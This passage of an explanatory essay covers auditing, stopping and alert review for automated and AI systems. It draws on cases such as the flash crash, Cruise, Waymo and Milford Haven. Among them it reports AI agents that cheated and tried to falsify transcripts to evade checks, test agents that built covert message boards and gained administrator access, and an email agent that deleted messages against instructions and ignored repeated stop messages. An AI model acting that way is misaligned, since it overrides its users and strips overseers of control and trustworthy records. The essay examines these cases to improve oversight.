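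Processing the records probably costs more than keeping them. Suppose the bank takes on 5,000 clients a day and each produces a transcript of a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes. A year of transcripts is about 7.3 terabytes, which would cost less than $200 a month to store at a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the messages, or around $300 per transcript. Ordinary transcripts would be shorter and cheaper to analyse, but the bank could still afford to analyse only a few closely.

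Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail where the stakes are low, and cite network engineers who log one packet of data in a thousand. Such sampling can reveal a pattern, but it is little use to a client who disputes one decision, because at that rate there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the decision was recorded. The bank would do better to keep a short record of every case, with the contents in the table above, and full transcripts only for the riskier ones.

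More detailed records also do more damage if they leak. The bank's logs would contain passports, credit histories and perhaps the agent's speculation about a client's honesty. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format to specify from the start what the logs contain, who can read them and how long they are kept. One way to do this is to keep names in a separate file under stricter control, so that an auditor can study most cases without knowing whose they are.

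The hardest problem may be that no single company has the whole record. The bank knows what it decided, the model's developer may know which version ran, and a credit agency knows what data it sent. Rao and colleagues list both logging across distributed infrastructure and the lack of information sharing about incidents as open problems. OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect their records because the same stolen credentials turned up in both. A bank can avoid depending on such a coincidence by attaching one case number to every request it sends and requiring its suppliers, by contract, to keep that number and hand over the matching records.

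### Whether audit prevents anything

An audit can't prevent a single, irreversible error that has already happened, such as a payment that went out last week, but many faults repeat, and an audit can prevent the later errors. Suppose a fault causes ten wrong decisions a day and would otherwise go unnoticed for three years. An audit that finds and fixes it after 30 days comes too late for the first 300 wrong decisions but prevents the other 10,650, or 97% of the total.

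That works only if the auditor finds the real cause and someone acts on it before the next case. OpenAI had several chances to do so. On 27 June, responders to an alert found that agents in a cybersecurity test had improvised a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and the next day agents created a new one. OpenAI had the records it needed, and its staff had read some of them. The company concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

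Audits can also deter people from causing harm. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Telling villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Olken measured missing spending against independent engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost, so villages couldn't improve their results by falsifying receipts. Audits deter only people who expect to be audited, believe the audit will find the truth and have something to lose.

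It is less clear that AI agents respond the same way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in the Hugging Face case wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating. Many kept cheating and looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. An audit that relies on records the agent can alter may encourage concealment more than good behavior.

Audit can also give victims proof that helps them obtain redress when a harm is discovered late. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair reported payments of over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people. To provide proof, the record of the person's own case has to survive, and the person or a court must be able to obtain it and find an expert who can interpret it. Where records are missing, the state may have to provide redress without proof. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions by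 statute, and the compensation schemes offer fixed sums, such as £75,000 or £600,000 depending on the scheme, to people who don't want a full assessment of their losses.

Proof can also prevent harm if it arrives early enough. For many subpostmasters, prosecution, conviction and the loss of their business followed the false shortfall. Evidence of a software fault or a remote change could have prevented much of that harm if the defence had received it before trial.

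## Interruptibility: whether the system can be stopped in time and safely

A supervisor who has evidence of a fault still has to stop the system. Whether that works depends on four questions, which the bank could ask about its halt on the doubled invoices:

1. Does the stop command reach every running part? If the payment software runs on eight servers and the command reaches seven, the eighth keeps paying.
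2. Does it act within the time budget? The bank had 60 minutes, and its halt took effect after 75.
3. Is there a safe state to stop in? The bank can hold payments for an hour with little harm, but if it holds them over payday, customers miss their rent.
4. What happens if nobody responds? If the manager doesn't pick up the phone, the payments may continue until someone else notices, or they may stop automatically.

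People can easily overestimate what a stop will fix. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file, for instance, did little for the machines that had already crashed. A stop mechanism can also break without anyone noticing, because it is rarely used. If it breaks once every ten years on average and the company tests it once a year, it will be broken about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4%.

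### Five kinds of stop

| Kind of stop | At the bank | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Hold all payments for an hour, then resume | The fault is still there when payments resume |
| Overriding one action | Cancel one duplicate payment | The software sends the next duplicate |
| Withdrawing permissions | Revoke the software's authority to send money | Payments already on their way may still arrive |
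| Shutting down | Turn the payment software off | Wages go unpaid, and restarting may be slow |
| Undoing | Ask recipients' banks to return the money | Recipients may have spent it |

These stops require different amounts of understanding. A supervisor can pause payments on suspicion alone and resume them if the suspicion proves wrong. Undoing requires a correct diagnosis, as Knight Capital's staff found when their attempted repair spread the fault. It therefore often makes sense to pause first and then decide what else to do.

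### A five-second pause in the futures market

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Much of the early selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A fund manager was using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

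That rule allowed selling to cause more selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the program's sales for about nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their sales raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers. If such trading doubles the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program with this rule raises its sales from 4,500 a minute to 9,000, even though there are no new buyers.

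The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a joint report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators. According to a passage quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the minutes before 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, longer-term sellers, including the one running the program, sold more than 80,000 contracts, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

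A person could not have paused trading in time. CME's safeguard was designed to act when stop orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, were about to set off a cascade of further sales. Someone watching prices would have seen the cascade only after it had begun. Even a supervisor who needed ten seconds to understand the screen and five to press a button would have paused trading at 2:45:43, ten seconds after the actual pause had ended. The supervisor would also have wondered whether bad news justified the fall. The software could act without an answer to that question, because a needless five-second pause does very little harm.

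The timing is fairly good evidence that the pause helped. Prices had been falling for minutes and turned within seconds of it, and the regulators' slides, SEC and CFTC (2010), date the start of the rebound to the pause. Some of the recovery may still have been a coincidence, since we can't know what prices would have done without the pause.

The pause did not stop everything, however. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. A second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, which undid some of the harm the pause had not prevented. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the pause had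 worked well that day but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

### The Cruise collision

CME's software could stop trading without identifying why prices were falling, but a vehicle may need much more information to stop safely. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) commissioned an investigation by a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed both with a California regulator.

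The taxi braked, hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise had designed the taxi to move after some collisions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software either kept the vehicle where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. Just before this impact, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and classed the collision as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but it moved anyway because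 its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

The taxi finally stopped because of a much simpler signal. The woman's body resisted the movement, one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction and halted the taxi. It never recognised that there was a person under the vehicle. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without this second stop the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

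The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition, which need not be the least risky one available. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them, even if that meant blocking traffic.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the update. The company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles when this one happened. At a rate of one per 100 million miles, the chance of any such collision by then would have been about 5%, so the 100-million-mile figure looks optimistic.

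A rule that the vehicle must always stay still would not be safe either, for example on a railway crossing. In an earlier recall report, Cruise (2022) wrote that a taxi had to choose between "two different risk scenarios" when it stopped in front of another vehicle. Whether a stopped vehicle is safe depends on its surroundings, so software that misreads them can make an unsafe stop even when the brakes work.

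### Systems that cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight has no immediate safe state because it has to reach a runway. Regulators allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes where the nearest suitable airport is three hours away on one engine. Whatever keeps the aircraft flying has to work throughout that diversion. If a backup system fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during a three-hour diversion is about 0.3%. The same backup would almost never fail during the ten seconds a car needs to pull over.

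Pilots can switch off an autopilot at once, but someone then has to fly the aircraft. If they don't know its speed or altitude, switching off the autopilot replaces one danger with another. Stopping a system like this means handing over control, so the time people need to take over counts against the time budget.

A ventilator leaves much less time. If it stops, a patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes, so staff need a hand-squeezed bag within reach. If software that adjusts the ventilator's settings starts making bad adjustments, the nurse needs a way to turn off the software while the ventilator keeps running at settings a clinician has chosen.

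Designers can often separate the function that must continue from the automation that may be faulty. A bank, for example, could keep a simple program that pays wages from a fixed list, so that staff can shut down the main payment software on payday. The fallback must not share the main system's faults, for example by reading the same corrupted list.

### Telling an agent to stop

People often try to stop an AI agent by sending it a message. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described one such attempt in posts reproduced in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"* (Willison, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to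 look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to.

The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and between 6:01 and 6:03 she sent three messages telling it to stop, while it kept running commands. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

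Yue says that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more, and that her original instruction was lost as a result. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that this instruction was the oversight mechanism. Compaction explains why the deletions began, but it is less clear why her later messages had no effect. The software may have held them back until a series of commands had finished, or the model may have received them and carried on deleting.

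An instruction is another input to the system the user wants to stop. It works only if the software delivers it, the model still has it when choosing the next action, and the model follows it. When Yue killed the processes, the operating system ended the program regardless of what the model had retained. Jason Lemkin's freeze on changes to his database was also only an instruction, and it failed too.

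Killing the processes would not have stopped a copy of the agent on another machine. Revoking the agent's access in the email account's settings would have cut off every copy that relied on it, and Yue could probably have done that from her phone. The deletions may also have been easier to undo than to stop, because at least one command in the screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash, where most email services keep them for a while.

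Instructions remain useful for changing what an agent does without losing its work. But anyone who relies on an agent also needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent itself, and should test that method beforehand from wherever they expect to be when something goes wrong.

### When nobody answers

Yue was watching, but many systems depend on a person who may not respond at all. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined a crash in Philadelphia in which the driver of a Ford with partial automation failed to respond to stopped vehicles ahead. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must always be ready to take over. The investigators pointed to a possible combination of substance use, inattention and speeding, and thought the driver had probably relied too much on the automation.

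Designers can have the system continue with a flagged action unless someone vetoes it, which Baum and Laux call a switch, or halt unless someone confirms it, which they call a gate. If staff who respond always decide correctly, and respond equally often under either default, the outcomes differ only in cases that nobody answers.

Suppose the bank flags 1,000 payments a month and staff get to 800 of them in time. A fraudulent payment that goes through costs $10,000. False stops are costly too, at $1,000 each on average, because some customers lose a house purchase or miss a tax deadline. The losses from the 200 unanswered cases depend on how many of them are fraudulent:

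| Share fraudulent | Fraudulent and legitimate payments | Loss if they continue | Loss if they halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 and 190 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| 9.1% | 18 and 182 | about $182,000 | about $182,000 |
| 20% | 40 and 160 | $400,000 | $160,000 |

In general, halting causes less expected harm when

share harmful > cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + cost of a harm let through)

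The threshold here is 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or 9.1%, regardless of how many cases go unanswered. Slow staff increase the losses under either default without changing which one is better.

The relevant figure is the share of unanswered alerts that are real, which may be much higher than the average across all alerts. In a flood of alerts, staff fall behind just when most of the alerts are real. The bank could let payments continue on ordinary days and switch automatically to halting them when the number of unanswered alerts passes a limit.

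The cost of a false stop also depends on how long it lasts. If holding a payment for an hour costs only $50 on average, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, and a short hold is worthwhile for almost any flagged payment. The bank still has to decide what to do with the payment if nobody has reviewed it by the end of the hour.

It is less safe to assume that people decide correctly when the system halts by default, because staff who have to confirm everything may develop approval fatigue. If they start approving without checking, the bank has the delays that come with halting and still takes the losses it would have taken had the system continued by default.

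### Whether an easy stop does more harm than good

If anyone can stop a system easily, some people will stop it for no good reason. Suppose any analyst at a bank can halt all payments, and analysts do so 20 times a year. Two of these halts each catch a fault that would have cost $1 million, and the other 18 are mistakes. A full halt costs $50,000 an hour and lasts four hours, mostly because staff have to work out how to restart. The 20 halts cost $4 million and save $2 million, so the bank would be better off if analysts couldn't halt payments.

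The usual reply is that companies can make stops cheaper by stopping in stages and rehearsing the recovery. The first stage might hold only payments to new recipients, which costs $5,000 an hour. Suppose this narrower hold catches one of the two faults, and rehearsal lets the company find a fault and restart in only half an hour.

| Stop | Cost of 20 stops | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
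| Full halt, four hours | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million loss |
| Full halt, half an hour | $500,000 | $2 million | $1.5 million gain |
| Narrow hold, four hours | $400,000 | $1 million | $600,000 gain |
| Narrow hold, half an hour | $50,000 | $1 million | $950,000 gain |

Either remedy makes the button worth having. Rehearsal helps more in this example because the narrow hold misses a fault. The bank could do better still by starting with the narrow hold and widening it if money keeps leaving, provided someone checks soon enough.

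Cruise's taxis already had graded stops. Its 2022 safety report listed five levels of malfunction. At the mildest, a vehicle could finish its shift, and at the next it returned to the depot under stricter limits. At the third and fourth, it pulled over, or slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. At the most severe, it stopped quickly in its lane. Collision responses were graded too, and on 2 October the software misclassified the impact and selected too mild a response. Grading reduces the harm from false stops, but it adds a decision that can go wrong. When the situation is unclear, the better choice is the stop that would do the least damage if mistaken. For a taxi that has just hit something unidentified on a city street, that usually means staying still, since a mistaken stop would probably block a lane for a few minutes.

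Rehearsal matters for staff as well as for software. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee told the investigators that staff had abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman found no mention of any practice for such events and recommends practising regularly. A drill would probably have shown that the playbook took too much work to follow, while Cruise still had time to shorten it.

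## Alert queues and exception review: what is flagged and who has time to look

A hold or a halt helps only if an alert reaches someone in time. Software usually selects which events become alerts, and a small team works through them. The process can fail because the software doesn't flag a harmful event, or because it flags so many others that nobody gets to the harmful one before it does damage. Fixing one of these problems often makes the other worse.

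### Where to set the threshold

Many detectors score each event, and the company sets the threshold above which an event becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, especially when real problems are rare.

Suppose a system takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of the alerts are true. Reviewing every alert at five minutes each would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 eight-hour shifts.

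The table shows how the results might change if the company moved the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Shifts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 30,000 | 0.3% | 313 |
| Medium | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |
| High | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 11 |
| Very high | 40 | 100 | 29% | 1.5 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 20 more harmful actions a day and requires 94 more reviewer shifts. If a shift costs $400, each extra catch costs about $1,900. Lowering it from medium to low catches only 7 more, at about $11,900 each. A company that loses $5,000 from each harmful action should therefore choose the medium threshold, even though more than 99% of its alerts would be false. This assumes that the company can find 105 reviewers a day and that they judge the last alert of a shift as well as the first. If it can staff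 only 11 shifts, the high threshold is the better choice, because at the medium threshold reviewers would leave about nine in ten alerts unopened.

### When staff are right to dismiss an alert

When most alerts are false, good reviewers dismiss most of them, so a high dismissal rate is weak evidence of carelessness, as research on hospital prescribing shows. Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate orders, and they can override many of the warnings. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) found that clinicians at one US teaching hospital overrode about 73% of these three kinds of warning. Across all alert types in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The share was close to 100% for duplicate orders and allergies, but very low for suggestions to change a drug because of poor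 kidney function.

In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-Rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), Adrian Wong and colleagues studied 2,448 overrides of medication alerts and judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. By these rates, inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the actual or potential harm.

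A hospital would do better to have pharmacists review a sample of each type of override than to tell its doctors to override fewer warnings. After the review, it could remove the warnings that doctors nearly always override correctly, and make the ones they often override by mistake harder to dismiss. Doctors who were only told to override less might start withholding drugs that patients need.

### How long an alert waits

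Even a true alert is of little use if it waits too long. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, alerts that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can clear μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive, then

mean wait in hours = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ))

For a reviewer who can clear 12 cases an hour, the model gives these waits before a review starts:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over an hour |
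|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 4% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 11% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 34% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes | 58% |

When arrivals rise from 6 to 11 an hour, the work less than doubles, but the average wait becomes 11 times as long. Alerts sometimes arrive in clusters by chance. A reviewer with free time soon clears a cluster, while one who is nearly always busy still has most of it waiting when the next one comes. If the time budget allows an alert to wait an hour, a reviewer receiving 11 alerts an hour will reach a third of them too late. Idle time keeps waits short, so a manager who sees a reviewer idle half the day and assigns more work will make alerts wait longer.

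Once arrivals reach 12 an hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 13, it grows by an average of one case an hour. In practice, staff with such a backlog tend to hurry or close cases unread, so the overload may appear as poor reviews instead of a long queue.

Alerts wait less when a larger team shares one queue, even if the workload per reviewer is the same. If ten such reviewers share a queue and 110 alerts arrive an hour, each reviewer is busy 92% of the time, but the mean wait is about 4 minutes because someone is usually about to finish. This is a good reason to have reviewers share a queue.

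Automated systems can add cases to a review queue much faster than a company can hire reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about software teams, whose capacity to review code doesn't grow when their AI agents write more of it. If a team doubles its agents and the cases needing review rise from 6 an hour to 12, a reviewer who used to have half the day free will have no spare time to clear a backlog.

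### Alerts that arrive together

A single fault can set off hundreds of alerts at once, which violates the model's assumption that alerts arrive independently. Suppose ten reviewers can clear 120 alerts an hour and normally receive 60. A faulty update then raises 1,000 alerts within a few minutes. The next alert waits about eight hours, and with the usual 60 still coming in each hour, the team needs nearly 17 hours to clear the backlog. A monthly event like this raises the average arrival rate only from 60 an hour to about 61.4. A company that plans its staffing from monthly averages would hardly notice the event in its figures, even though that is when it most needs the reviewers.

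### Waymo's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed and waits for their answer. For that decision, the remote worker is an approval gate. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the event, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation caused a backlog.

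Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual number, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the city's mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire.

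Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition, though over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how many were due to dark traffic lights. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That appears to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 cars were operating and many must have stopped more than once.

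People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city couldn't easily get through to Waymo either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the head of the city's emergency department, who said dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One caller waited 53 minutes. The hotline was meant for times when a car was in the way, but the blackout overloaded both the hotline and the queue of requests from the cars.

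Waymo had few remote staff compared with its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. They respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously. If the same number had been on duty in December and all of them had dealt only with the blackout area, each would still have had 12 cars there. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, among remote staff, only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle.

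One worker for 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't know how often the cars request it. US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for that information, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to answer. Waymo also withheld its count of stops at first. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative cited trade secrets on 9 January, three weeks before the company disclosed the number. At the March hearing, Waymo still wouldn't say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

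Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the 5G network failed. Waymo's filing instead cites the number of requests. This is more convincing, because a surge of requests could reach the staff only if many of the cars were still connected. The backlog may also have made itself worse. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculates that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have made delays spiral. The simple queue model assumes that a longer queue doesn't cause more arrivals, but on a city street it can, because each waiting car may leave another stuck behind it.

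Halting until someone answers was a reasonable default for a single car. A needless two-minute stop at one quiet intersection does little harm, so weighing the harm of a false stop against the harm let through by not stopping would favour waiting. But that rule treats the harm of a false stop as fixed. When dozens of cars stop at once on crowded streets, each additional one is more likely to trap others or block an ambulance.

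Philip Koopman, the robotaxi safety researcher, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That is a good reason to finish trips in progress, but it doesn't explain why the company waited to stop accepting new ones. Dark traffic lights had been a problem across the city for hours, so Waymo could have reduced the number of cars on the road before its staff fell behind.

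### The Milford Haven refinery

Waymo's staff faced many copies of nearly the same question. Many different alarms at once can be harder to handle, because the important one may be hidden among the rest. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously. HSE published its findings in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997).

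A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that couldn't drain. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise and respond to 275 alarms, or one every two and a half seconds. HSE found that the plant had too many alarms, that the company had prioritised them poorly, and that control room displays didn't give operators an overview of the process. It also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

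In 1999 EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, published guidance on alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. Under this guidance, an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes. If there are more than 100 in that time, operators are likely to stop using the alarm system. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at a rate of about 250 every ten minutes.

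These limits are much stricter than the 12 cases an hour in the queue example. An operator can often acknowledge an alarm in seconds, but also has to find the cause and act on it while running the rest of the plant. The number of alarms is an imperfect measure of this work, because ten alarms that each need a complicated response may be too many, while a hundred that clearly come from one broken pump may be manageable. But a company can count alarms from its logs every week, so the limits are a useful early warning of overload.

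Waymo's cars stopped when nobody answered, so a late answer in San Francisco left a car in the road. The refinery at Milford Haven kept running, so a late answer there allowed the vessel to keep filling.

### What never enters the queue

A team can clear every alert within minutes and still miss most of the harm, because reviewers see only what is flagged. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a workflow in which one AI model screens the work of other agents and passes doubtful items to a second model for review. The workflow's main reliability risk is that the screening model releases an error that the second model never sees, and a human reviewer in the second model's place would miss it for the same reason.

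Exception review is especially weak against confident errors. If an AI system flags an invoice for review only when its confidence is below 80%, and it reads $1,500 as $15,000 with 99% confidence, no reviewer sees the mistake. Reviewers who see only flagged cases may come to think that the system flags all its errors, because every error they see was flagged.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent or a tool had flagged something as wrong in only 31% of the runs, and no response to a flag fully corrected the error. Yet in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. An exception rule based on these flags would have missed most of the failures, although better checks could have used the evidence in the record. An AI model labelled the records, and the researchers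 had no human labels to check its reliability on most of these questions. The study also covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such checks would raise.

Whole payment channels can also be missing from the queue. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement, the bank's automated monitoring left out all domestic transfers through the ACH network, which carries payments such as wages and bills, as well as most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, about $18.3 trillion in transactions went unmonitored, 92% of the bank's total volume. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and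 2023.

In the product formula, this is a failure of coverage. If harmful transactions had been spread evenly across the bank's volume, monitoring could have caught at most 8% of them, even with perfect detection and unlimited staff. Harm is rarely spread evenly, and criminals who learn which channels a bank ignores will probably move there. Reviewers can't see this problem from the queue, since leaving out a channel makes the queue shorter and the staff look more efficient. To find such gaps, someone has to compare everything the system can do with what the monitoring covers, and check a random sample of the activity it didn't flag.

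### How much review an agent needs

A company can't work out from an AI agent's accuracy alone how many cases people will have to check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases of a clinical audit. Each system searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers then looked for the rule that required the least clinician review while meeting a reliability target for the agent and clinician together, and tested it on cases they hadn't used to choose it.

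GPT-5.4 was right by itself in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, but Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a month, that is a difference of 960 reviews. If each review takes ten minutes, GPT-5.4 needs 160 more hours of review a month than Sonnet 5, or about one more full-time reviewer, even though it is slightly more accurate by itself.

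Such a difference can arise because agents differ in how often the cases they are unsure about are the ones they get wrong. Suppose a clinician has to correct 50 errors to reach the target. If half of the reviewed cases are wrong, that takes 100 reviews, but if only a third are wrong, it takes 150. A company choosing between agents should therefore measure how many errors each one sends for review as well as how many it makes.

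The study covers one kind of task, and a different rule for choosing cases might narrow the gap or reverse it. At 76% reliability, almost a quarter of the final results may be wrong, which would be unacceptable for many clinical decisions. Higher reliability targets would generally need more review.

The review needed can vary as much within one system. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) concerns a model that extracts facts about road crashes from police reports. To make 90% of the flagged records correct, people would have to review none of them for six of the 16 facts, but 72% for the most demanding one, whether someone had driven the wrong way. These estimates compare the model with people's own readings. When the researchers instead compared it with the incomplete codes already in the crash database, eight of the nine facts they could check both ways seemed to need review of nearly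 every flagged record. A poor reference can therefore lead a company to pay for unnecessary reviews.

### Testing the remedies

Suppose a bank receives 600 alerts at once, 30 of them for frauds that will become irreversible after an hour. Its ten reviewers can check 120 alerts in that time. If they check them in random order and make no mistakes, they will stop about 6 of the 30 frauds.

The table tests five remedies on this queue, with assumptions that are plausible but invented.

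| Remedy | Assumption | Frauds stopped | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by risk | The top 120 alerts include 18 frauds | 18 | Timely review of the 480 alerts ranked lower |
| Grouping related alerts | 500 alerts come from one new payroll account, and a ten-minute check clears them all, but 5 are frauds | 25 | Individual review of the 500 |
| Raising the threshold | Only the top 120 events become alerts | 18 | Any review of the other 480 |
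| Calling in reserve staff | Ten more reviewers start after half an hour | 9 | The cost of keeping ten people available |
| Slowing the system | The bank holds all 600 payments until someone has reviewed them | 30 | Prompt payment for 570 legitimate customers |

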